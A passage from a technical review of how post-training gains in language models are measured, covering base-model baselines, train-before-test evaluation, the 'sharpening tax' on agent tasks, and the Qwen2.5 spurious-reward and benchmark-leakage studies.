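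Benchmark rankings can agree and still be wrong. If a model is better at medicine than at mathematics, benchmarks in those subjects should rank it differently, and heavy fine-tuning might erase that difference along with those caused by uneven exposure to the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70% before, and that this factor rose with pretraining compute. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning removes differences in exposure, but it could also mean that fine-tuning hides the models' separate strengths.

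Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which is higher than the agreement of either with most other subjects (0.66 to 0.77 on average). This counts against the second interpretation. If fine-tuning merely made every benchmark rank models by compute, there would be no reason for tests of the same subject to agree more than tests of different ones.

### Cost and the choice of practice data

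Train-before-test takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to fine-tune their models, compared with about 400 to evaluate them. Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer benchmarks would be enough if benchmarks rank models similarly, which would offset some of the added compute. Some companies do not let outsiders fine-tune their models, though this is less of a problem for base models with published weights.

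Choosing the training data is a harder problem. The choice seems to matter little for ordinary multiple-choice tests, since fine-tuning on MMLU's training questions also equalized scores on ARC and HellaSwag. It matters more for reasoning tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. A difference of that size between two models would normally count as a major result. Some tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition, have no official training set, so the evaluator has to choose one. Wang and Heckel propose avoiding this choice by using reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions.

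This dependence on the practice data is especially a problem when one of the models has already trained on instruction data. If the practice dataset resembles what that model saw, it gains little while the other model catches up, but if the style is different, it may have to unlearn its earlier response style. Repeating the comparison with two or three practice datasets would show whether the ranking depends on the choice, but each repeat requires training and testing every model again.

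Testing how well base models predict new text takes less compute than fine-tuning them and gives similar rankings. Zhang and colleagues collected text from 2025 that none of their models could have seen, from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and research papers, and ranked the models by how well they predicted it before any fine-tuning. For base models, this ranking agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. For chat models, the average was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning making models worse at predicting general text while improving their benchmark scores.

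A base checkpoint trained on a lot of instruction data could drift towards the chat models in this respect, and its loss on fresh text would then understate what it can learn to do. The agreement was high even with Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 among the study's base models, but this is reassuring only for amounts of instruction data like those in 2024 models. Mixtures that devote a whole late phase to instructions and worked solutions would need a new test.

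## How much does post-training add if the baseline has already begun it?

People usually measure what post-training adds by subtracting a model's score before it from the score after. The difference is too small if the "before" model has already trained on instruction data, because its score then includes part of the effect of assistant training. It is too large if the base model scored badly only because it hadn't learned the test's format. Both errors can affect the same number, so a published gain could be too high or too low.

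### Two differences between three checkpoints

Suppose we ran one test on three checkpoints of the same model, and the clean base model scored 40, the base model that the developer released scored 60, and the final assistant scored 80.

Reported gain = final − released base = 80 − 60 = 20

Hidden part = released base − clean = 60 − 40 = 20

Anyone who compares the two released models will report a gain of 20 and miss the 20 points that came earlier.

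The hidden part may not all come from instruction data, because the learning rate and the rest of the data mixture usually change late in pretraining too. Li and colleagues at Bilibili saw scores rise sharply when the learning rate began to decay, with or without instruction data. Using a checkpoint from before the decay as the clean baseline would therefore exaggerate the hidden part. A fairer baseline is a model that went through the same decay without the instruction data, but developers rarely train one because it means repeating an expensive phase, which took 400 billion tokens at Bilibili.

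Bilibili trained a version of its base model without instruction data. That version averaged 50.61 on six benchmarks, while the released base model averaged 64.92, so measuring post-training's gain from the released model leaves out about 14 points. Although the release is unusually open, we can't compute the gain from the released base model to the chat version, because Li and colleagues tested the chat version only on their own set of about 300 prompts, with a different scale.

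Some of the 14 points may also come from the scoring method. On HellaSwag and ARC, Li and colleagues scored each model in both the cloze and the answer-letter format and kept the higher score, so a model that had learned to answer with letters had a second way to score well.

### Base models in an unfamiliar format

A clean base model's score of 40 may understate what it can do. Chan and colleagues point out that evaluation software often extracts the first thing that looks like an answer and ignores the rest, so it marks the model wrong even if the model then corrects its mistake.

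The error can be very large. Wang and Heckel list a Llama model with 3 billion parameters whose original paper reported MATH500 scores of 0.6% before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after. When Wang and Heckel had given both versions the same brief training on the test's questions, the versions scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gain fell from 49.4 points to less than 6. The "before" model had already been trained on questions joined with their answers, so instruction data doesn't prevent this error if the test uses a different format.

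Suppose that in the earlier example the clean model could have scored 55 in a format it knew, and the released base model 62. The hidden part would then be 7 points and the reported gain 18, so most of the original hidden part would have been knowledge of the format.

The usual remedy is few-shot prompting. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, used it with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which they instruction-tuned themselves. The base Llama 2 13B scored close to chance without examples, but with them its scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of the instruction-tuned versions. They did not subtract the base models' scores from the tuned models' scores, because the tuned models had seen far more task data than fits in a prompt. Few-shot prompting can also lower scores, as it did for the Qwen2.5-Math base models.

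Authors who want to show a gain also have little incentive to find the best prompt for the baseline. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the models' scores before reinforcement learning were "significantly underreported".

### Giving both models the same practice

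Wang and Heckel's method is a form of train-before-test that needs no practice dataset. In the first stage, they run reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model what a response should look like. For MATH500, they use a question from the easiest level.

The second stage uses the benchmark's own questions but not their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and every response that agrees with the most common answer gets a reward. To a first approximation, the model ends up giving the answer it already gave most often. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 15%, the most common answer will almost always be right, and training makes the model give it more often. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces that answer.

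Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After the practice, that lead nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. The same happened with the 1.5-billion-parameter version and across four benchmarks.

The exceptions were the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which kept a consistent advantage. DeepSeek made these by training smaller models on responses from its R1 reasoner. Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which may even have held these models back, since they tend to reason at length. So post-training seems able to add something that brief practice doesn't, at least when a much stronger model provides the examples.

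The 27-point gap is less reliable than the result after practice because it comes from the original papers, which used different test methods. Wang and Heckel ran all the later tests themselves, so the gap may have shrunk partly because they scored every model the same way. They also took the base model's published score from Liu and colleagues, whose tests showed that it depends strongly on the prompt.

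### What practice on the test questions can show

Memorization of the test is an unlikely explanation for these results. The models saw only one answer, in the first stage, but they could still have settled on fixed responses to particular questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel trained models on 250 of the MATH500 questions and tested them on the other 250. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, although the models still adapted to this type of question.

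A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning is itself post-training. In the second stage on MATH500, the model trained for 300 steps with four questions in each, generating about 38,000 responses. One of the fine-tuned versions in the comparison had trained on only about 1,200 problems. If both models perform equally well after reinforcement learning, the base model may have had the ability all along, or reinforcement learning may have taught it roughly what the earlier fine-tuning taught the other model.

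The method gives some reason to prefer the first explanation. Agreement among a model's own answers contains no information about which answer is right, so training on it cannot easily teach new mathematics. But it can turn a model that is right 40% of the time into one that is right almost every time, which helps someone who asks only once. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains are artifacts of familiarity with the task. I would say, more narrowly, that the fine-tuned models learned to reliably give an answer that the base model already gave often.

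Their clinical experiment, in which models diagnosed patients from their records, shows the risk of using agreement as a reward. When Qwen2.5-1.5B skipped the first stage, it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, so they agreed almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 25%. With both stages, Gemma-3-1B's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 42.3%, so the training can also reveal ability that a direct test misses.

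Qwen had already put question-answer pairs into the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, and the comparison includes no version without them, so it doesn't measure how much they contributed. It shows that many teams added little to this particular base model, but they might have added more to one pretrained without such pairs.

### Repeated attempts at agent tasks

If post-training mainly makes a model more reliable, a base model should do about as well as its post-trained version when it gets many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps by calling tools. Such tasks are probably hard for base models, because ordinary web text contains few examples of them.

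They compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. One benchmark was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a model handles requests by calling the right functions over several turns. The others were WebShop, where it must buy a product that matches a description, and ACEBench, another test of tool use. Each model attempted each task 128 times. If c of n attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

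pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

The base models ran in a harness, a small program that writes the prompt and turns the model's text into tool calls. The prompt listed the tools as Python functions and explained how to call them, but included no examples of solved tasks. The harness also stopped the model if it began writing the user's next message or a tool's reply. The post-trained models used their own chat templates instead, because the harness lowered their scores on average.

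Post-trained models usually solved more tasks on the first attempt, but the larger base models often overtook them when given more attempts. The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, where the base version solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts and the post-trained version only 56.0%. The post-trained version solved 26.0% of the tasks on every attempt, while the base version solved none that reliably. That left 30.0% of the tasks that the post-trained version solved only some of the time, compared with 87.6% for the base version, so it had less to gain from extra attempts.

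Small models showed a different pattern. The base version of Ministral 3 3B solved 24.0% of the BFCL tasks at least once, while the post-trained version solved 61.5%. Post-training taught this model skills it could hardly perform before, such as writing well-formed tool calls.

### The sharpening tax

Oh and colleagues summarize the change in one number. They first measure how much a model gains from extra attempts, up to a limit of K:

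A(K) = Σₖ [pass@K − pass@k], for k from 1 to K − 1

S(K) = A(K) / [(K − 1)(1 − pass@1)]

Tax(K) = S_base(K) − S_post(K)

A(K) is large if a model solves many tasks only after several failures. Dividing by 1 − pass@1 adjusts for how many tasks were still unsolved after the first attempt. A positive tax means the post-trained model gains less from repeated attempts than the base model.

Suppose the limit is three attempts and the base model's pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Then A is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, and S is 0.35 / (2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.22. If the post-trained model scores 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57, its A is 0.09 and its S is 0.09 / (2 × 0.50) = 0.09. The tax is about 0.13, even though the post-trained model scores higher at every number of attempts.

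So the tax doesn't measure lost ability, despite its name. It was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, but in 12 of those 36 the post-trained model still solved more tasks within 128 attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) argues that an improvement in pass@k cannot by itself show that post-training preserved what the starting checkpoint could do. It is better to read the tax together with pass@1 and pass@128.

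The tax also has a baseline problem, because it is a difference from the released base model. Oh and colleagues prove that if post-training makes a share λ of tasks either always solved or never solved, whatever their difficulty, A falls by exactly that share. Suppose late pretraining had already done this to a share μ. The total loss since the clean model would be:

1 − (1 − μ)(1 − λ)

With μ = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, the total loss is 65%, but someone who starts from the released base model will measure only 50%.

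### Which base models already knew the tool format?

Oh and colleagues also tested eight of the base models without the harness, using the chat template and tool-call parser from each model's post-trained version. The table gives the percentage of BFCL tasks that each model solved on a single attempt.

| Model | Base, chat template | Base, harness | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
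| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0 | 2.2 | 23.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 32.8 | 78.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0 | 8.3 | 31.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.0 | 13.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 19.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.9 | 14.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.9 | 33.8 | 69.8 |

Six of the eight base models scored zero on BFCL with the chat template, even when given 32 attempts. Only the two Qwen3.5 models wrote tool calls that the parser could read. In the same setting, the other six solved between 16% and 56% of the ACEBench tasks on one attempt, so the template didn't make them incoherent in general. They probably failed on BFCL because of the syntax of the tool calls.

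A zero like this makes the format error easy to see. On BFCL, post-training seems to add 78 points to Gemma 4 31B with the chat template but 45 with the harness. For Qwen3.5-4B, the harness is the worse choice and raises the apparent gain from 33 points to 44. On ACEBench, the larger Qwen3.5 base model scored 52.6% with the harness and 69.9% with the chat template, so its gain is either about 30 points or about 13.

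Qwen3.5's success is what we would expect if the checkpoint had seen tool calls in its chat version's format, and it fits the model cards' statement that the control tokens were trained. It is stronger evidence than a high answering rate on mathematics, because a model is unlikely to guess the exact syntax. The Qwen2.5 models scored zero despite their reputation for answering like an assistant, so training on question-answer pairs evidently doesn't teach this format. But Oh and colleagues did not examine the training data, and a prompt that describes the tools may also give a capable model some clues about the syntax.

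Qwen3.5 also showed the mildest sharpening of the four families. On WebShop, the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved sometimes but not always fell only from 73.4% to 70.6%, while for Gemma 4 31B it fell from 87.6% to 30.0%. This could be because Qwen3.5's pretraining had already included assistant and tool-use data, which would have left post-training less to change.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. The published values of the tax at 128 attempts average 0.026 for Qwen3.5, 0.031 for Ministral 3, 0.035 for Qwen2.5 and 0.075 for Gemma 4, so the tax for Qwen3.5 is only slightly lower than in two of the other families. If Qwen3.5's base models had already gone through much of the sharpening, they should have solved a fair number of tasks on every attempt, but they did so for at most 1% of the tasks on any benchmark. That rate could be low because the harness uses plain text, where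 habits learned in the chat template may not show.

Qwen may instead have used a gentler post-training method, or one that mostly changed the model's reasoning mode, which Oh and colleagues switched off. They call their analysis observational because the developers do not disclose their exact training data. Testing the explanation would require giving the same post-training to two base models that differ only in exposure to tool-use data.

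### Base models that beat their chat versions

The reported gain from post-training is sometimes negative. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, giving each 20 attempts per question. On GSM8K without solved examples, the base version of Llama 3 70B beat the tuned version by 32.7 points. On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base model scored higher in six of eight pairs.

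With eight solved examples, the tuned Llama model reached 91.5% on GSM8K, close to the base model's 95.4%. Instruction tuning evidently hadn't destroyed its ability to solve the problems, so the large gap without examples probably reflects the prompt or the scoring. An unfamiliar setup can hide a post-trained model's ability too.

The attempts were not equivalent either. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues started the responses with different likely first tokens and then always chose the most probable continuation. For the tuned models, they sampled responses at random. The first method forces the responses to begin differently, which can be a considerable advantage when only one has to be right. They leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

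The grading software also affected the results. On MATH500, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat its chat version by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 with another. The MedCalc results may contain an error, because the base versions of SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B have identical scores in six of seven categories. These two models also show the largest gaps in favor of the base version. The safest conclusion is that a base model can match its chat version when it gets many attempts and a suitable method, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' results for larger models.

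### Comparing final models instead

The three-checkpoint subtraction shows when the score rose, but not whether early instruction data made the final model better. Answering that requires a fourth score, from the clean model after the same post-training. If the clean model also rises from 40 to 78, the early data contributed only 2 points to the final 80, although the hidden part was 20. If it rises only to 60, the full 20-point advantage lasted through post-training.

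In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison at NVIDIA. They argue that agent benchmarks are unreliable before post-training, and they found that substitute measures for base models did not predict the final results well enough. So they judged each checkpoint by its score after the same fine-tuning.

In one experiment, a Nemotron model was given 100 billion tokens of mid-training, with and without records of agents at work. These records made up about a tenth of the standard mixture and were formatted in the model's chat template. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

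| Mid-training | After 33 billion tokens of fine-tuning | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Without agent records | 56.1 | 60.5 |
| With agent records | 57.9 | 63.5 |

The advantage from mid-training on chat-formatted agent records grew from 1.8 to 3.0 points as fine-tuning continued, so in this case the later fine-tuning did not replace what mid-training had added. A 3-point difference on one benchmark could partly be noise, but after the longer fine-tuning, the model mid-trained on the records also led on the other two benchmarks.

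The answer can depend on how much post-training follows. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that for most models, scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

s(N) ≈ s(N₀) + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

N₀ is the smallest amount of data tested, and k is the gain from using ten times as much. Suppose the released base model scores 60 at N₀ and a clean one scores 50, and both gain 10 points per tenfold increase. The clean model then needs ten times as much data as the released one to reach 80. If the clean model instead gains 15 points per tenfold increase, the two models need the same amount of data to reach 80, despite their different starting scores.

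A correction for the hidden part that is measured on one model may not apply to others. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 post-training runs from two starting models on up to 1,532 competition problems. Runs from the same starting model largely improved the same rarely solved problems, but the improvements correlated only weakly (0.25) between the two starting models. This suggests that what post-training adds depends heavily on the starting model. Neither model was a clean baseline, since one was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the other was a DeepSeek-R1 distillation that had already been through post-training.

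## What did reinforcement learning teach models that started from Qwen base checkpoints?

In 2025, much of the research on reinforcement learning for reasoning started from Qwen models. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, is too large for most research groups to train, so groups that wanted to reproduce the R1-Zero result used smaller base models, most often Qwen2.5. Some also tried other families. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, covered Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math. But the successes came overwhelmingly from Qwen, as *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes, and Llama was hard to improve in the same way.

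Qwen2.5's gains are weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can teach if its pretraining had already included assistant training or the test questions. Researchers began to doubt that it was an ordinary base model when they found that it improved even with incorrect rewards.

### Rewards with no information about the answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rules that gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

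| Reward | Which responses earned a 1 | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a wrong answer that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

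Random rewards produced nearly three quarters as much improvement as correct ones. Among the eight models trained next, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with incorrect rewards, but the Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or incorrect ones. Someone who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore have credited it with a gain that random rewards would also produce.

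Incorrect rewards may still carry some information, because a wrong answer can be close to the right one. Random rewards carry none, and the ratings GRPO computes from them average zero. Shao and colleagues trace their effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one batch of responses can move a token's probability. For each token, GRPO maximizes:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, A is the response's rating, and ε sets the limits. When ρ is above 1 + ε, only negative ratings have an effect, and they lower the token's probability. When ρ is below 1 − ε, only positive ratings have an effect, and they raise it. If a token starts at a probability of 0.85 and ε is 0.2, the upper limit on its probability is 1.02, which it can't reach. Of these two one-sided effects, only the upward one can then occur, so likely tokens become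 likelier.

Random rewards would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although nothing ran the code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of responses containing Python eventually rose to 95.6%.

To test whether the habit of solving problems with code raised the score, Shao and colleagues made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The team conjectures that Qwen2.5-Math saw many solutions with code in pretraining. If so, random rewards brought out something the model had learned from instruction data, since a problem followed by such a solution is instruction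 data.

The role of clipping is less certain. When the team turned clipping off, the same improvement did not appear within 650 steps, but results varied so much that some runs improved by chance.

### How much of the gain came from the prompt?

The starting score of 49.4% depends on Qwen's official prompt. Liu and colleagues had measured 69.0% for the same model when they gave it only the question. From that baseline, correct rewards added about 9.5 points and random rewards added about 2, which is roughly one standard error on 500 questions. These gains are approximate because the two teams used different evaluation software. Shao and colleagues also found that replacing the default prompt with irrelevant placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

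Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment and also concluded that training largely brought the model up to the score it already had without the template. The chat version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gained little because it had already been trained on the template and so had less to recover. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least score higher than the starting model does with few-shot prompting.

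Wu and colleagues assume that Qwen's base models had never seen a dialogue template. That would explain the low starting score. It is also compatible with Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining on question-answer pairs, since those pairs may not have used the template. Qwen Pilot (2026) also describes the boxed answer as the "native" format of the Qwen2.5-32B base model. Reinforcement learning went more smoothly when the prompt asked for that format.

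On this benchmark, then, much of what random rewards taught Qwen2.5-Math was probably to answer as well with the official prompt as it already did without one. This doesn't explain why it did so well without one.

### Had Qwen already seen the test?

One possibility is that MATH500 was in the pretraining data. Wu and colleagues tested this by cutting off each question partway and letting the model continue. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model reproduced the missing text exactly.

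| Share of the question shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65.8 | 40.2 | 17.8 |
| 60% | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 39.2 | 8.2 | 0.6 |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. This was unusual for the model, which correctly completed only 8.2% of questions from their first 40%. The mathematics version did this much more often.

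New questions served as the control. Given the first 60% of each question in a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, none of the three models reproduced the rest of any question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 20% of the AIME competition questions from 2024 and none from 2025. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen had trained on many of the older questions.

It is less clear how many answers the model had memorized. When given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. But a model that fills in the rest of a question can then try to solve it, so a correct answer does not prove that it remembered the solution.

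Wu and colleagues also wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five operations each and tested it on 300 others, then did the same for ten operations. Answers were often long decimals, which the model rarely got exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true answer b:

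r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / (|b| + 10⁻⁶), 1)

Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model until it surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave unstable results, with small gains that faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random-reward gains on MATH500 came from leaked questions, because mathematical strength alone should have helped on new problems too.

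The new problems differ from MATH500 in other ways, though. They are long numerical expressions, and the official template and Qwen's habit of writing Python may affect results on them differently. So while the experiment shows that correct rewards can teach Qwen something on problems it has not seen, leakage may not be the only reason random rewards helped on MATH500.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside Qwen2.5 and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling answers. But these tests count a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may have learned to solve some of these questions, or failed them at first only because of the prompt, so this evidence is also inconclusive.

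### Random rewards on a model with known data

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains from random rewards in checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public. The gains were on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked.

Reinforcement learning did not help checkpoints from early in pretraining, whether the rewards were correct or random. By the end of pretraining, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, but correct rewards raised this by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

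The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these produced most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit when they trained the finished OLMo 2 7B, though they also used a different test.

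Mao and colleagues then tested whether the mid-trained checkpoint improved more only because it wrote better responses. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) had proposed such an explanation, arguing that a stronger model produces fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce. Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. On responses from the pretraining checkpoint, the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 points and the mid-trained checkpoint gained 4.5. On responses from the mid-trained checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. Better responses helped both checkpoints, but the mid-trained checkpoint also gained more from the same responses.

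In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and how to present the answer, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run. Without that instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so the model probably became better at using what it knew when it saw that kind of request.

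This is roughly what we would expect if mid-training had partly taught the model to answer requests and reinforcement learning then made it do so reliably. But OLMo 2's mid-training added Flan instructions together with other task-focused data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the instruction format or the added subject matter caused the result.

### Can Llama be made to respond like Qwen?

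Another approach is to change the pretraining of a model that responds badly to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same reinforcement learning method. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer, and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores improved only slightly, except on GSM8K, where its score fell.

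They then mid-trained copies of the Llama model on different mixtures of 20 billion tokens and repeated the reinforcement learning. Mathematical web pages from the MegaMath-Web-Pro collection improved the results significantly, while the FineMath-4plus collection helped only slightly and did not stop the repetition. Replacing a tenth of the MegaMath text with questions and short solutions brought no further gain after reinforcement learning. Adding 1% general instruction data to that mixture, however, improved performance after about 200 steps and made response length steadier. Long worked solutions helped more than short ones but made training unstable.

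One version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, mid-trained on 220 billion tokens, matched Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning. Much of Llama's improvement came from good mathematical text, and a small amount of instruction data helped the model benefit from the questions and solutions.

That final result does not show that mathematics alone closed the gap, because the last 20 billion tokens were 30% questions with solutions and 10% instruction data. Wang and colleagues had also used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to refine the main web collection in the first 200 billion tokens. They list separating the question-answer format from its content as future work.

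Rahman, Shen and colleagues came closer to separating them in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They started from the Llama-3.2-3B base model and trained one copy on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned versions of both models on the same 43,500 questions, paired either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning under three difficult conditions: only eight training problems, wrong answers for 70% of the problems, or rewards based on a majority vote.

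Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces learned substantially from reinforcement learning with eight problems and with majority voting, and the extra mathematics made the gains much larger. Models fine-tuned on final solutions mostly failed to learn, even after the extra mathematics. Both fine-tuning sets consisted of requests and responses, so this format was clearly not enough. The traces contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions, but Rahman and colleagues consider both amounts negligible beside the 52 billion tokens of mathematics.

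The comparison of Qwen with Llama also had a baseline problem, because the models had been through different amounts of acknowledged post-training. It used Qwen's base models but Llama's Instruct models, since the Llama base models did not follow the required format reliably enough. Qwen's base models were usable only because they already behaved enough like assistants.

Still, the results depended on the subject as well as the model family. In mathematics and science, Qwen kept most of its gains when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong, while Llama got worse once half were. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen also got worse once half the answers were wrong. Experience with mathematics and science would explain why Qwen lost its advantage on the puzzles, but a general habit of answering questions would not.

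### When pretraining is fully controlled

None of these teams knew exactly what Qwen or Llama had been trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on generated arithmetic stories. They kept the data for each stage separate, so the models could not have memorized the problems used in later stages. They also counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

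When pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on such problems but did not improve pass@128. On harder problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42% when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which were just beyond what the model had learned but which it could still occasionally solve.

In another test, the team varied the share of pretraining data that came from a second kind of story, using only its simplest problems. When these stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, the model's skill did not transfer to them during reinforcement learning. At 1%, it transferred even to problems with 20 operations. If large models behave similarly, a share of pretraining data too small for outsiders to notice could determine whether reinforcement learning appears to work.

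With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning also beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The experiments show that earlier exposure matters even without leakage. But the models are tiny, and because all their pretraining data consisted of problems with solutions, the experiments cannot compare instruction data with ordinary text.

### Leaked questions, instruction data or better mathematics?

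*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of the random-reward gains as unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. I think the explanations are more compatible than they seem, because they account for different parts of the results.

Leakage is the best explanation for Qwen's word-for-word completions, and it probably inflated the MATH500 score that training recovered. Results on the 2025 AIME questions, written after the models' training data cutoff, are consistent with this. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards worked clearly better on those questions, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But leakage cannot explain OLMo 2's gains on newly generated problems.

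General instruction data is not enough to make a model respond to random rewards as Qwen does. Shao and colleagues also tested Llama's Instruct models and a version of OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning. Random rewards did little for these models, though all of them had certainly trained on instructions. Instruction data better explains Qwen's unusual sensitivity to prompts and how easily it produces answers that a program can score.

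Stronger mathematics pretraining best explains why correct rewards help Qwen more than Llama, since adding mathematics to Llama's training narrowed the gap. It doesn't explain why a model would score almost 20 points lower with an official prompt. Mathematics pretraining also isn't fully separate from instruction data, because part of Qwen2.5-Math's mathematics data was questions with answers.

To separate the effects of mathematics data and instruction data, someone could continue training four copies of one pre-anneal checkpoint: one with extra mathematics, one with general instructions, one with both, and one with neither. Each copy would then go through reinforcement learning with correct rewards and, separately, with random rewards, on both old and new problems. Bilibili's two models, one trained with instruction data and one without, already provide half of this comparison.

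### What to test before crediting reinforcement learning

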